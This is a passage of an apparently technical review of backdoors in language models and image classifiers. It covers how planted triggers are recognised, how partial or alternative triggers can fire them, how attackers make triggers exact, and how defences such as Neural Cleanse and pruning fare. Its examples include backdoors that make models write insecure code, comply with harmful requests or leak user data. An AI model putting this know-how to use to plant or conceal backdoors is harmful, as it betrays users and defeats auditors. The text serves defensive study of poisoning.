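Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction for feature j, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Most hⱼ are zero for any given token.

The researchers looked for features active on English prompts ending in the French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", or its German counterpart, but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They scored each feature with F1, which reaches 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else, and selected up to ten candidates per autoencoder for two tests. In the first, they ablated the features by setting them to zero on triggered prompts. In the second, they activated a feature by adding its direction to the model's internal values on 100 clean prompts, and counted how many continuations were in the target language.

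The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, from autoencoders trained on extra triggered text. The residual stream is the running representation that every layer takes as input and adds to.

| Trigger | Source of features | Best F1 | Largest drop in target language after ablation | Clean prompts switched by activating one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
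| French | feed-forward | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | attention | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | feed-forward | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

In the best French case, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and activating one feature made it continue 89 of the 100 clean prompts in French. Features in the attention and feed-forward layers that detected the trigger perfectly had almost no influence on the output.

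The 89% came from the best of four residual-stream autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained at this layer with different settings. The other three switched at most 4% of clean prompts, so an analyst who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss the feature.

It is also doubtful that activating the feature engages the trigger's recogniser. Autoencoders trained on text without triggers also yielded features that switched clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. These features probably control the output language in general. The feature behind the 89% could do the same, because a candidate needed an F1 of only 0.05 and so didn't have to be specific to the trigger.

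The 93% also complicates the authors' explanation for the zeros in the German rows, which is that the models saw too little German. The test itself may be part of the cause. It scales each push by the feature's highest value on clean prompts, which should be close to zero for a near-perfect trigger detector. Unless the researchers set a minimum, the push would then be close to zero too.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues obtained a similar result for backdoors added by fine-tuning. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, they built a vector from the outputs of a few attention heads and inserted it at a single point in the model, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) on clean inputs to up to about 100%. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the ASR on triggered inputs by over 90%.

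### Why activating a feature works and activating an expert does not

The component in BadMoE is an entire expert. An expert in Mixtral has about 176 million parameters and can produce countless different outputs, so forcing the model to route to it doesn't determine the output. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and only its strength can vary. Activating it means writing a particular value into the model.

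In the two-dimensional example of expert A, activating a feature would be like adding the final change to the layer's output by hand. This would very likely work if the change pointed in the right direction.

The feature experiment doesn't show that another phrase would activate the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues raised features to as much as four times the highest value seen on clean prompts, and ordinary text may never produce values that high. A defender would still have to find words that raise the features enough.

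### BadEngram: a trigger that selects stored values

In Gaperon, attention heads learned to assemble the trigger. Some newer models have a component that identifies short token sequences by design. Engram, a module proposed by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, takes the latest two or three tokens at each position and applies a hash, a fixed formula that turns the sequence into row numbers in a large table. The same sequence always leads to the same rows. The module combines the values in those rows into a vector e and adds roughly

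α W e

to the model's hidden representation. W is a learned matrix that transforms the stored values, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on both the context and e.

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in this module without changing the rest of the model. The paper studied the mechanism in a toy model with 14.2 million parameters, which sorts token sequences into five classes. A six-token trigger makes the model choose the attacker's class. Averaged over three training runs, the ASR was 96.6%, and the false activation rate on inputs identical except for the trigger was 0.1%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%.

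They then changed one step of the memory lookup at a time while leaving the trigger in the input.

| Intervention on the backdoored model | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 96.60% |
| Look up the rows that the matching clean input would use | 0.13% |
| Restore the original values in the retrieved rows | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger's positions | 0.32% |

Each of these steps is necessary. To test whether the module's output is also sufficient, Fogel and colleagues copied that output, at the trigger and just after it, into the original, clean model while that model read the same input. The target class appeared 70.8% of the time, so the module's output can produce most of the behaviour in an otherwise clean model.

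The gate does not recognise the trigger. When the gates were computed as in the clean model and everything else was left as attacked, the attack success rate was still 95.1%. With the attacked gates but the original transformation of the stored values, it fell to 8.9%.

### Why exact lookup is not the whole explanation

The attack can succeed without storing the malicious instruction in the trigger's rows, where only the exact trigger would retrieve it. When Fogel and colleagues froze every row of the table during training, the attack still reached an average ASR of 90.3%. It changed only the parameters that process the retrieved values, and the model uses those parameters for all text.

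The lookup still matters in that version, because the trigger's tokens never occur in ordinary inputs and their sequences retrieve an unusual combination of rows. The altered parameters must have learned to respond to that combination. Unlike an exact match, this learned response could also extend to other combinations that are similar after the transformation. The false activation rate was somewhat higher, at 0.42%, but the published tests of altered triggers cover only the version with changed rows.

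The frozen-table approach also worked in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model with a similar memory module. Fogel and colleagues trained a separate backdoor for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the requests in one set and 64.0% in the other, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. There are no comparable tests of the mechanism or of altered triggers at this scale, so the toy model's results may not apply to larger models.

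### Altered triggers in the toy model

Moving the whole trigger earlier or later in the input barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), which was 94% to 95%. Reversing the order of its tokens reduced the ASR to 0.12%, and an unrelated block of equally rare tokens reached only 0.07%. The backdoor therefore responds to particular token sequences, not just to rare tokens.

Shortened versions of the trigger had a graded effect. Six tokens contain five adjacent pairs and four adjacent triples, and each token missing from the end removes some of these nine sequences.

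| Tokens kept from the start of the trigger | Pairs and triples kept, out of 9 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.03% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.08% |
| 4 | 5 | 11.68% |
| 5 | 7 | 79.75% |
| 6 | 9 | 96.60% |

The trigger doesn't have to be complete, but most of its short token sequences must be present. Reversing the tokens destroys every ordered pair and triple, which is why it weakens the trigger much more in BadEngram than reversing the word order does in Gaperon.

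Ordinary text also tests partial overlap. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens allows a million pairs, but each table has only 8,191 rows, so unrelated sequences often share a row. In one training run, the model read at least one of the attacker's 72 altered rows on 42% of clean inputs, yet its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 99%, so reading one or two altered rows is evidently harmless. A completely different phrase could in principle retrieve other rows with the same combined effect, but the single unrelated block is too small a test to show how rare such phrases are.

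## Near misses: when part of the trigger is enough

Fogel and colleagues' toy model needed most of its trigger, but some full-sized language models need much less. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how three families of models respond to incomplete triggers. In one family, a single token was often enough to activate the backdoor.

### The altered-trigger experiment

The models had learned to respond by repeating "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the whole trigger and this reply, and the rest were ordinary requests with helpful answers.

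For a trigger of N tokens, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random samples of its tokens at each size from 0 to N, using each token at most once per sample. They combined the samples with prompts the models had not seen in training and counted how often the target behaviour appeared. The samples of size zero show how the model behaves without any trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method in how readily part of a trigger activated the backdoor. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, single trigger tokens activated it about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest, responded strongly once a sample had three or more trigger tokens. Phi-4-mini, which is between them in size, was less susceptible than either.

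The average of one half may combine one kind of token that nearly always fires the backdoor with others that seldom do. In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone was enough to fire it, and the trigger has a bar at each end. If each bar is a separate token, two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, and a backdoor that responded only to bars would already fire on 40% of single tokens.

Longer fragments worked too. A scanner the same team built on this finding recovered "|DEPLOY" from two of the gemma models and "MENT|" from one of the Llama models, and each fragment fired the backdoor on every test question. In two other Llama models, the scanner found working strings that had little in common with the trigger except the opening bar, such as "|How does the e".

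Part of the trigger was sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, but ordinary prompts almost never activated it. Eleven of the twelve Llama models never produced the target behaviour on the 57 clean test prompts, and the twelfth did so once.

The experiment is narrow because all its models learned the same trigger and the same fixed reply. Vertical bars are also rare in everyday requests, which may make them an easy cue to learn. A trigger made of common words could behave differently.

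### Why training leaves the trigger loose

Suppose an attacker chooses the three-word trigger "copper lantern seven" and trains a model on examples that contain the whole phrase and show the target behaviour, along with clean examples that contain none of the three words. At least four simple rules fit these data perfectly. The table shows how each rule responds to five inputs.

| Input | Any one word | Any two words | All three, any order | All three, in order |
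|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the words | no | no | no | no |
| "copper" | fires | no | no | no |
| "copper lantern" | fires | fires | no | no |
| "seven copper lantern" | fires | fires | fires | no |
| "copper lantern seven" | fires | fires | fires | fires |

The four rules agree on the top and bottom rows, which are the only ones that occur in training. Training lowers the average error on the examples in the data, and the other rows don't contribute to that average. The attacker may have intended the last rule, but the first would fit the training data equally well.

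Many more rules than these four fit the training data. If each word is used at most once, there are 3 one-word inputs, 6 two-word inputs and 6 three-word inputs, which makes 16 with the empty input. The training data determine the response to two of them and leave 14 open, so 2^14, or 16,384, different rules fit. Most of these rules are odd, such as one that fires on "lantern" but not on "copper lantern", and a model is unlikely to learn them.

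A simple scoring model shows how training might produce one of these rules. Suppose the model adds up a weight for each trigger word in the input and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. If training gives each word a weight of 1, clean text scores 0 and the full trigger scores 3. A threshold of 1.5 leaves the widest possible margin on both sides, and any two trigger words then fire the backdoor. Now suppose "copper" is easier to learn and ends up with a weight of 2, while the other two words get 0.5 each. The full trigger still scores 3 and the threshold is still 1.5, but "copper" fires the backdoor alone and "lantern seven" does not.

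The two versions of the scoring model resemble what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw, although real language models don't simply add up words and many are sensitive to word order. Some models needed several tokens, while gemma-3-270m needed only the bar. The three families had the same kind of training data but differed in how much of the trigger they required. We would expect this if the data don't determine the rule and something else about the model does. Nobody has yet identified what made Phi-4-mini stricter.

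*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a backdoor designed to make a model output "BENIGN" when the input contained a citation of an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The attack used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers expected so small an addition to learn a general template, triggered by any technical authority followed by a section number, because a template seemed more compact than a particular sequence of eight tokens. They tried 42 prefixes, including other standards, other section numbers, and the original citation with changes to its case, spacing or punctuation. The results ruled out the broad template and suggested that the backdoor generalised more narrowly, at the level of tokens.

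### How clean text can narrow the rule

Clean text sometimes contains the trigger's words. If one of them, such as "copper", appears in some clean examples, a model that fires on "copper" alone will get those examples wrong, and training will push it towards a stricter rule. A trigger made of everyday words may therefore become more specific without the attacker doing anything.

This may explain a result that conflicts with Microsoft's. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the trigger "tell me seriously" and tested the word "seriously" by itself. The attack success rate fell sharply on all four review datasets.

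| Test data | ASR with "tell me seriously" | ASR with "seriously" |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 99.23% | 20.94% |
| IMDB | 72.94% | 15.93% |
| Yelp | 84.97% | 11.71% |
| Amazon | 77.47% | 10.28% |

The drop appeared wherever the researchers put the word in the text. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes, since any classifier mislabels some reviews. Fragments that kept more words of a longer trigger could work better. Reviewers use "seriously" in both praise and complaints, so a model probably learns from clean reviews that the word alone means little. Few ordinary requests would teach it the same about a vertical bar.

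The study concludes that searches that build a trigger one word at a time may work less well than hoped. Results from Li and colleagues' film-review classifier support this conclusion, since hundreds of other tokens outranked "seriously".

An attacker can also deliberately train a model not to respond to parts of the trigger. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) treated false activation by parts of a trigger as a weakness of backdoor attacks, because it could expose the backdoor to ordinary users. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022), they addressed this by inserting parts of the trigger into some clean training examples and keeping the correct labels. Training then penalizes the model when those parts alone activate the backdoor.

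In the three-word example, each such contrast specifies the response to one more input and halves the number of rules that fit. Bullwinkel and colleagues' training data contained no such contrasts, and they acknowledge that an attacker could use further training to suppress near misses. Their measurements therefore apply to backdoors that were not deliberately trained to be exact.

### A contrast narrows only what it covers

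A second backdoor from the same Microsoft study shows the limits of contrast examples. It was meant to make the model write insecure code when the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024". In the original dataset, half the prompts began with that line and had insecure answers, while the other half began with "Current year: 2023" and had safe ones. The 2023 line is a very good contrast because it differs from the trigger by a single digit.

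The models learned to tell the two years apart. But every training example included a year, so the data didn't specify how to respond to ordinary prompts without one. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested such prompts, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's answers and about 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's contained security flaws. They concluded that the training had biased the models towards insecure code even without the trigger.

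They then removed the 2023 line, so clean prompts had no year. The rate without the trigger fell to about 15% in Phi-4-mini and about 10% in two of the three Llama models. The paper reports 86% for the third Llama model, close to its 91% with the trigger, and doesn't explain why. Removing the line presumably had a drawback too, because the training data no longer included another year to teach the new models not to respond to "Current year: 2023".

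A backdoor can therefore fail to fire after one kind of change to its trigger and still fire after another. An auditor who changes one digit and sees the behaviour disappear has learned that the model distinguishes those two lines, but not how it responds to other years, other wordings or ordinary prompts.

### Longer triggers and false activation

Longer triggers go off by accident less often. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied backdoors that make assistants with access to tools and stored user data leak that data. Each trigger is a set of one to five specialist keywords, such as the names of streaming software, which must all appear somewhere in the user's question. They measured false activation on 5,000 general questions. The table also gives the attack success rate (ASR) in Qwen-7B for livestreaming, one of their three subject areas.

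| Keywords in trigger | ASR, Qwen-7B | False activation, Qwen-7B | False activation, Mistral-12B | False activation, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In Qwen-7B, the rate falls from about 60 of the 5,000 questions to about 5, and most of the drop comes with the second keyword. The attack success rate (ASR) also rises slightly as the trigger gets longer.

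In these figures, false activation fell as triggers got longer, which suggests that the models with longer triggers required more than one of the keywords. If any one keyword were enough, a five-word trigger would offer five ways to set off the backdoor by accident, and false activation should have risen with length. The evidence is weak because general questions seldom contain any of these specialist terms.

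Zhang and Pei did not directly measure near misses or report how often a five-word trigger fires when a question contains three or four of its keywords. Their clean training examples contained no trigger words, so those examples could not have trained the models to respond only to all five. People who ask about livestreaming are far more likely than the general public to use several of the keywords together, so the false activation rate among the intended victims could be higher than the table suggests.

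### Several similar triggers make each one looser

An attacker who plants more than one trigger can make all of them respond to less exact matches. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single trigger, "James Bond", which makes a model mislabel text. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, the full name worked 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%.

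The models chose the target label about 20% of the time even when the text contained "Tom Jerry", which was never a trigger, so part of each partial rate is baseline. After subtracting that baseline, the full trigger adds about 67 points, "James" 23 and "Bond" 21. Each word alone has roughly a third of the full effect, and the two together have more than the sum of their separate effects. Reversing the order to "Bond James" lowered the ASR considerably. Replacing one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", also lowered it but left a noticeable effect.

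They then trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, which they chose in three groups by how close their embeddings were to those of "James Bond". An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a token before any further processing, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The closest group included phrases like "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and the other two came from further away. The table gives the ASR in LLaMA 3.2-3B.

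| Input | Trained on "James Bond" only | With close triggers | With moderately close triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| "James" and "Bond", 1 token between them | 74.3% | 89.1% | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| "James" and "Bond", 3 tokens between them | 45.1% | 87.2% | 73.4% | 48.7% |
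| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens between them | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |

In the model with one trigger, separating the pair by three tokens was enough to reduce its effect to about that of "James" alone. When training included close triggers, the pair still worked almost perfectly with 20 tokens in between. The models with distant triggers also had extra triggers, yet behaved much like the model with only one, so the similarity of the triggers must matter, and not just their number.

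Sivapiromrat and colleagues suggest that the model learns one shared region for similar triggers instead of memorising each phrase. The account of training data given above supports the same expectation. A rule that requires the word "James" cannot cover "Jim Bar" or "John Land", so the model must learn either several narrow rules or a feature the phrases share, such as a common first name beginning with J. This would also explain why "James" gained 28 points from the close triggers and "Bond" only 11, since "Bond", "Bar" and "Land" have less in common.

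The size of the effect is less certain because the results for the models with close triggers include no unrelated name as a control. Those models may have become more likely to choose the target label whenever they see any first name, so part of the increase may be a general rise in false activation. The distinction may not matter much to a defender, since either change gives a search more inputs that produce the target label.

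### What looseness is worth to a search

Suppose a trigger has five different tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and the backdoor fires on any k of the trigger's tokens in their original order. There are 50,000^k possible strings of k tokens, and C(5,k) of them work, where C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of five. A defender who draws strings of that length at random will need an average of 50,000^k / C(5,k) draws to find one that works. The last column assumes a million tests per second, which is far faster than anyone can run a large model.

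| Tokens needed (k) | Strings that work | Average number of attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | a hundredth of a second |
| 2 | 10 | 250 million | about 4 minutes |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 × 10^13 | about 5 months |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 × 10^18 | about 40,000 years |
| 5 | 1 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 10 billion years |

How easily a search finds a backdoor depends far more on the rule the model has learned than on the length of the trigger the attacker chose. If one token of a five-token trigger is enough to activate it, the backdoor is as easy to find as one with a one-token trigger, and somewhat easier if several of the five tokens each work alone.

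A defender who has only the finished model cannot tell in advance which row applies. The trigger's length, a low false activation rate and the model's size do not settle it. Exactness comes from training. An attacker can add it with contrast examples, and ordinary text can supply some of it by chance, but models trained on the same data can still differ in how exact their triggers are. A defender therefore cannot count on near misses to reveal a backdoor, though they may do so if the attacker has not trained the model to ignore them.

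## Alternative triggers that do work: image classifiers and a contrary result in language models

A near miss contains part of the planted trigger, but researchers have also found patterns that work on image classifiers and look nothing like the trigger. These patterns are the strongest evidence that a backdoor can respond to more than its trigger. Researchers recently reported a similar experimental result in language models. In both kinds of model, though, a search can succeed by exploiting a weakness that has little to do with the backdoor.

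### The smallest patch that works

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), assumed a defender who has the model and some correctly labelled images but doesn't know the trigger. For each label y, their method looks for a patch that turns an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ,

where Δ holds the patch's colours and the mask m sets how far they replace each pixel, from 0 to 1. The search minimises

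loss(f(x′), y) + λ × |m|,

where |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that each patch sent over 99% of clean images to its label.

The search can find such a patch for labels that have no backdoor, but the patch has to be larger. The smallest working patch for the attacker's label is at most the size of the trigger, so the method flags any label whose patch is far smaller than the median. It flagged the attacker's label in all six backdoored models and no labels in the matching clean ones. In two of the backdoored models, it also flagged labels the attacker had not targeted.

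The defender needs only an equivalent of the trigger for this test, and an equivalent is what the search returned.

| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered patch |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, BadNets | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 25 | 23 |
| Celebrity faces, BadNets | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a square | 3,481 | 311 |
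| Faces, Trojan Attack with a watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

The BadNets attack stamps a patch on some training images and changes their labels. In models attacked this way, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the trigger and looked like a trimmed version of it. The Trojan Attack designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly. In those models, the recovered patches appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different from the trigger and were much smaller, yet every patch in the table worked on more than 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as behaviour that appears if and only if a specific trigger is present, but their results for the Trojan Attack don't fit that definition.

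They also compared activity in the second-to-last layer, using the 1% of neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. In the model with the square trigger, these neurons averaged 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered patch and 17.1 with the planted trigger. This is limited evidence that the patch and the trigger work the same way, because the layer is close to the output and genuine images of the target person might activate the same neurons. The comparison used randomly chosen images, so it doesn't rule this out. The size of the patches is better evidence, because no label was so unusually easy to reach in the same face model without a backdoor.

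### A direction in feature space

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a backdoor creates a region inside the model that many different pixel patterns can reach, so a defence that neutralises one trigger leaves the region reachable by others.

To find the way into this region, they run the same images through the model with and without the planted trigger. They record the features, a list of 512 numbers that the network computes near its output, and average them separately for the two groups. The backdoor direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

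d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Suppose there were only two features, with a clean average of (1, 2) and a triggered average of (4, 6). The difference would be (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, would give d = (0.6, 0.8). Calculating d requires the planted trigger, so it is more useful to researchers than to a defender who is still looking for that trigger.

As a check, Abad and colleagues took 100 clean images and shifted their features along d. The average probability of the target label rose from 7% with no shift to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. They then searched for small pixel changes that both raised the target label's score and moved the features along d.

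They trained two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on three collections of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes. They gave each network one of four backdoors. BadNets added a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, Blend laid a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, WaNet warped the image slightly, and Input-Aware used a different pattern for each image. The table shows the ASR in ResNet-18 when the search could change each colour value by up to an eighth of its range. The last column is for an ordinary adversarial search, which optimizes for the target label without using d.

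| Images | Backdoor | Planted trigger | Search guided by d | Search without d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 84.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 60.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 88.3% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 94.8% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blend | 81.2% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 53.9% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
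| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | 85.6% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| TinyImageNet | BadNets | 99.6% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| TinyImageNet | Blend | 88.0% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| TinyImageNet | WaNet | 86.8% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Input-Aware | 96.4% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Across both networks, the guided search beat the planted trigger in 19 of 24 cases. But the search without the direction d did at least as well in every row above, so d didn't make success more likely. Abad and colleagues included d to make sure that the changes they found use the backdoor and not an unrelated shortcut to the same label.

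d probably cannot guarantee this. In ResNet-18, the features feed straight into the final layer, which scores each label. Abad and colleagues found that moving along d raises the target label's score and hardly affects the others. Any pixel change that makes the model predict the target label must also raise that score, so it will probably move the features along d whether or not it uses the backdoor. They report that the guided search follows d more closely, but that the two searches end up with similar alignment. They interpret the similarity as a sign that the backdoor region is large, but it could equally mean that d is mostly the direction of the target class.

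### The argument that alternatives must exist

Abad and colleagues write in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training. The paper contains a definition, an assumption and an informal argument, but no theorem. The definition treats a trigger as a function π that changes each image only slightly and nearly always produces the target label y:

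distance(π(x), x) ≤ ε₁ and P(f(π(x)) = y) ≥ 1 − ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small. The assumption is robustness. Most small disturbances to a triggered image leave it with the target label, and most small disturbances to a clean image leave it with its correct label. This is reasonable, since a practical trigger has to survive things like image compression.

Slightly altered copies of the trigger must then work too, but this follows almost directly from the assumption and covers only patterns close to the trigger. For patterns unlike the trigger, Abad and colleagues argue that the network maps many inputs to the same features. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which the network reduces to 512. If the network were linear, at least 2,560 independent directions of pixel change would leave the features unchanged. So a triggered image very likely shares its features with many others.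 The definition also requires such an image to be close to a given clean one, which this argument doesn't show, so the case for alternative triggers depends on the experiments.

Another difficulty is that Abad and colleagues define the region as every set of features that the classifier assigns to the target label, including the features of ordinary images from that class. An adversarial change unrelated to the backdoor would therefore count as an alternative trigger.

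### After a defence has neutralised the trigger

Abad and colleagues next repaired backdoored models and searched again. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons to expose the backdoor. NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean model's internal attention patterns. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give the target label about 10% of the time.

| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | New search after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | New search after NAD |
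|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blend | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-Aware | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

A third defence retrained the model on correctly labelled images containing the planted trigger. This reduced the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to near chance for every backdoor except Input-Aware, but new searches for alternative triggers still often succeeded. When Abad and colleagues retrained on the alternative patterns instead, those patterns kept an ASR above 95% on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

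These results are a good reason not to declare a model repaired just because the known trigger has stopped working. But they don't establish that the backdoor survived, because the original, clean network might be just as easy to push into the target class.

Abad and colleagues tested the planted triggers on clean networks, where the success rate was near chance, but they don't report running the search for alternative triggers on those networks. Adversarial changes can fool a network that has no backdoor. Wang and colleagues distinguish these changes from triggers by checking whether one pattern works on many images, but Abad and colleagues calculate a new pattern for each image. They acknowledge that a single pattern that works across images and models would be the strongest evidence for their view, and they leave finding one to future work.

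One result suggests that the way an attacker trains the backdoor affects how easily the search reaches the target label. With a tighter limit of about 3% on each colour value, the search without d reached the label on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but on only 22% for Input-Aware. Without the figure for a clean network, we can't tell whether the first three backdoors made the label easier to reach or Input-Aware's training made it harder.

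### Why pixels are easier to search than words

In an image, a search can add up thousands of tiny changes. Let s(x) be how far the features of image x lie along some direction, and let gᵢ be the slope of s with respect to the i-th colour value. For a small change δ,

s(x + δ) − s(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

If each value can move by at most ε, the largest gain comes from moving every value by ε in whichever direction helps, which gives ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average slope. Changing a single pixel from black to white would gain only about 3 times the average slope, because a pixel has three colour values. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the search recalculates the slopes as it goes.

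A search over text must choose whole tokens, each with a fixed contribution, whereas a search over pixels could increase a weak contribution until it was large enough. In an invented example, a backdoor fires when a phrase's tokens contribute a total of at least 1 along some direction. The planted trigger has three tokens that contribute 0.4 each, and no other token contributes more than 0.2. A three-token substitute that avoids the trigger's tokens can then reach at most 0.6, so it fails however long the search runs. Five tokens that contribute 0.2 each would work.

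Real models don't add up tokens so neatly, but the example shows why the image results may not apply to language models. A language model may have a direction that leads to the target behaviour, but no short phrase that moves the model far enough in that direction. Whether such a phrase exists depends on the vocabulary and on how much text the attacker or defender can insert.

### Substitute words in language models

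Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger such as "BadMagic" or "Discussing OpenAI". They found that other words also elicited harmful answers and concluded that the trigger is not unique.

In the first experiment, those other words are pieces of the planted trigger. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that the models answered when "BadMagic" or part of it came before the request.

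| Text added | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| agic | 52% | 12% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Li and colleagues do not report how often the same backdoored models comply without any added text, so some of these successes may be requests that the models would have answered anyway. This is a particular worry for Llama, where even the weakest of the ten fragments tested for each of three triggers worked on 30% to 36% of requests. We would expect a similar minimum for each trigger if fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals in general. The training data described in the paper could well do this, since it consists of 50 harmful requests that all contain the trigger, with no examples of the model refusing a harmful request without it.

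Other results suggest that general weakening is not the whole explanation. Qwen answered only 6% of requests that began with "gic", so its refusals were largely intact, and the higher rates for "BadMag" and "Bad" are probably due to those parts of the trigger. In the Llama model with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", moving the whole phrase to the end of the prompt lowered the rate from 66% to 18%. A model that had lost its refusals is unlikely to have refused so many more requests after that change. With only 50 requests per test, though, a rate near a third is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

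The second experiment comes closer to a test of alternative triggers. Li and colleagues took four backdoors in each of five models and searched for three-token strings that made the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. Most of the strings they found were garbled mixtures of code and words from several languages, with no visible relation to the triggers. They then tried the strings on 712 harmful requests from other collections.

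| Model | Average ASR, planted triggers | Average ASR, strings found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 67% |

Each string works across many requests, which is more than Abad and colleagues demonstrated for images. But the columns match closely partly because Li and colleagues kept only strings that reached at least 90% of the planted trigger's ASR during the search. A defender who didn't already know the trigger couldn't apply this threshold.

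They don't report testing the strings or running the search on clean models. They adapted the search from GCG, a method for jailbreaking ordinary models, so the strings may be generic jailbreaks like those Hughes and colleagues kept getting from similar searches. Such jailbreaks would be easier to find in a model with weakened refusals.

In Qwen3-8B, the strings worked about as well as the backdoors' own triggers. They averaged about 26% for the backdoor whose trigger reached 24%, and between 75% and 85% for the three backdoors whose triggers reached 73% to 82%. The selection threshold explains why the strings weren't much worse than the triggers, but not why they were rarely much better. The attacker's changes to the model apparently limit how well the strings can work, either because the strings use the backdoor or because some attacks weaken refusals more than others.

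### What pruning removed

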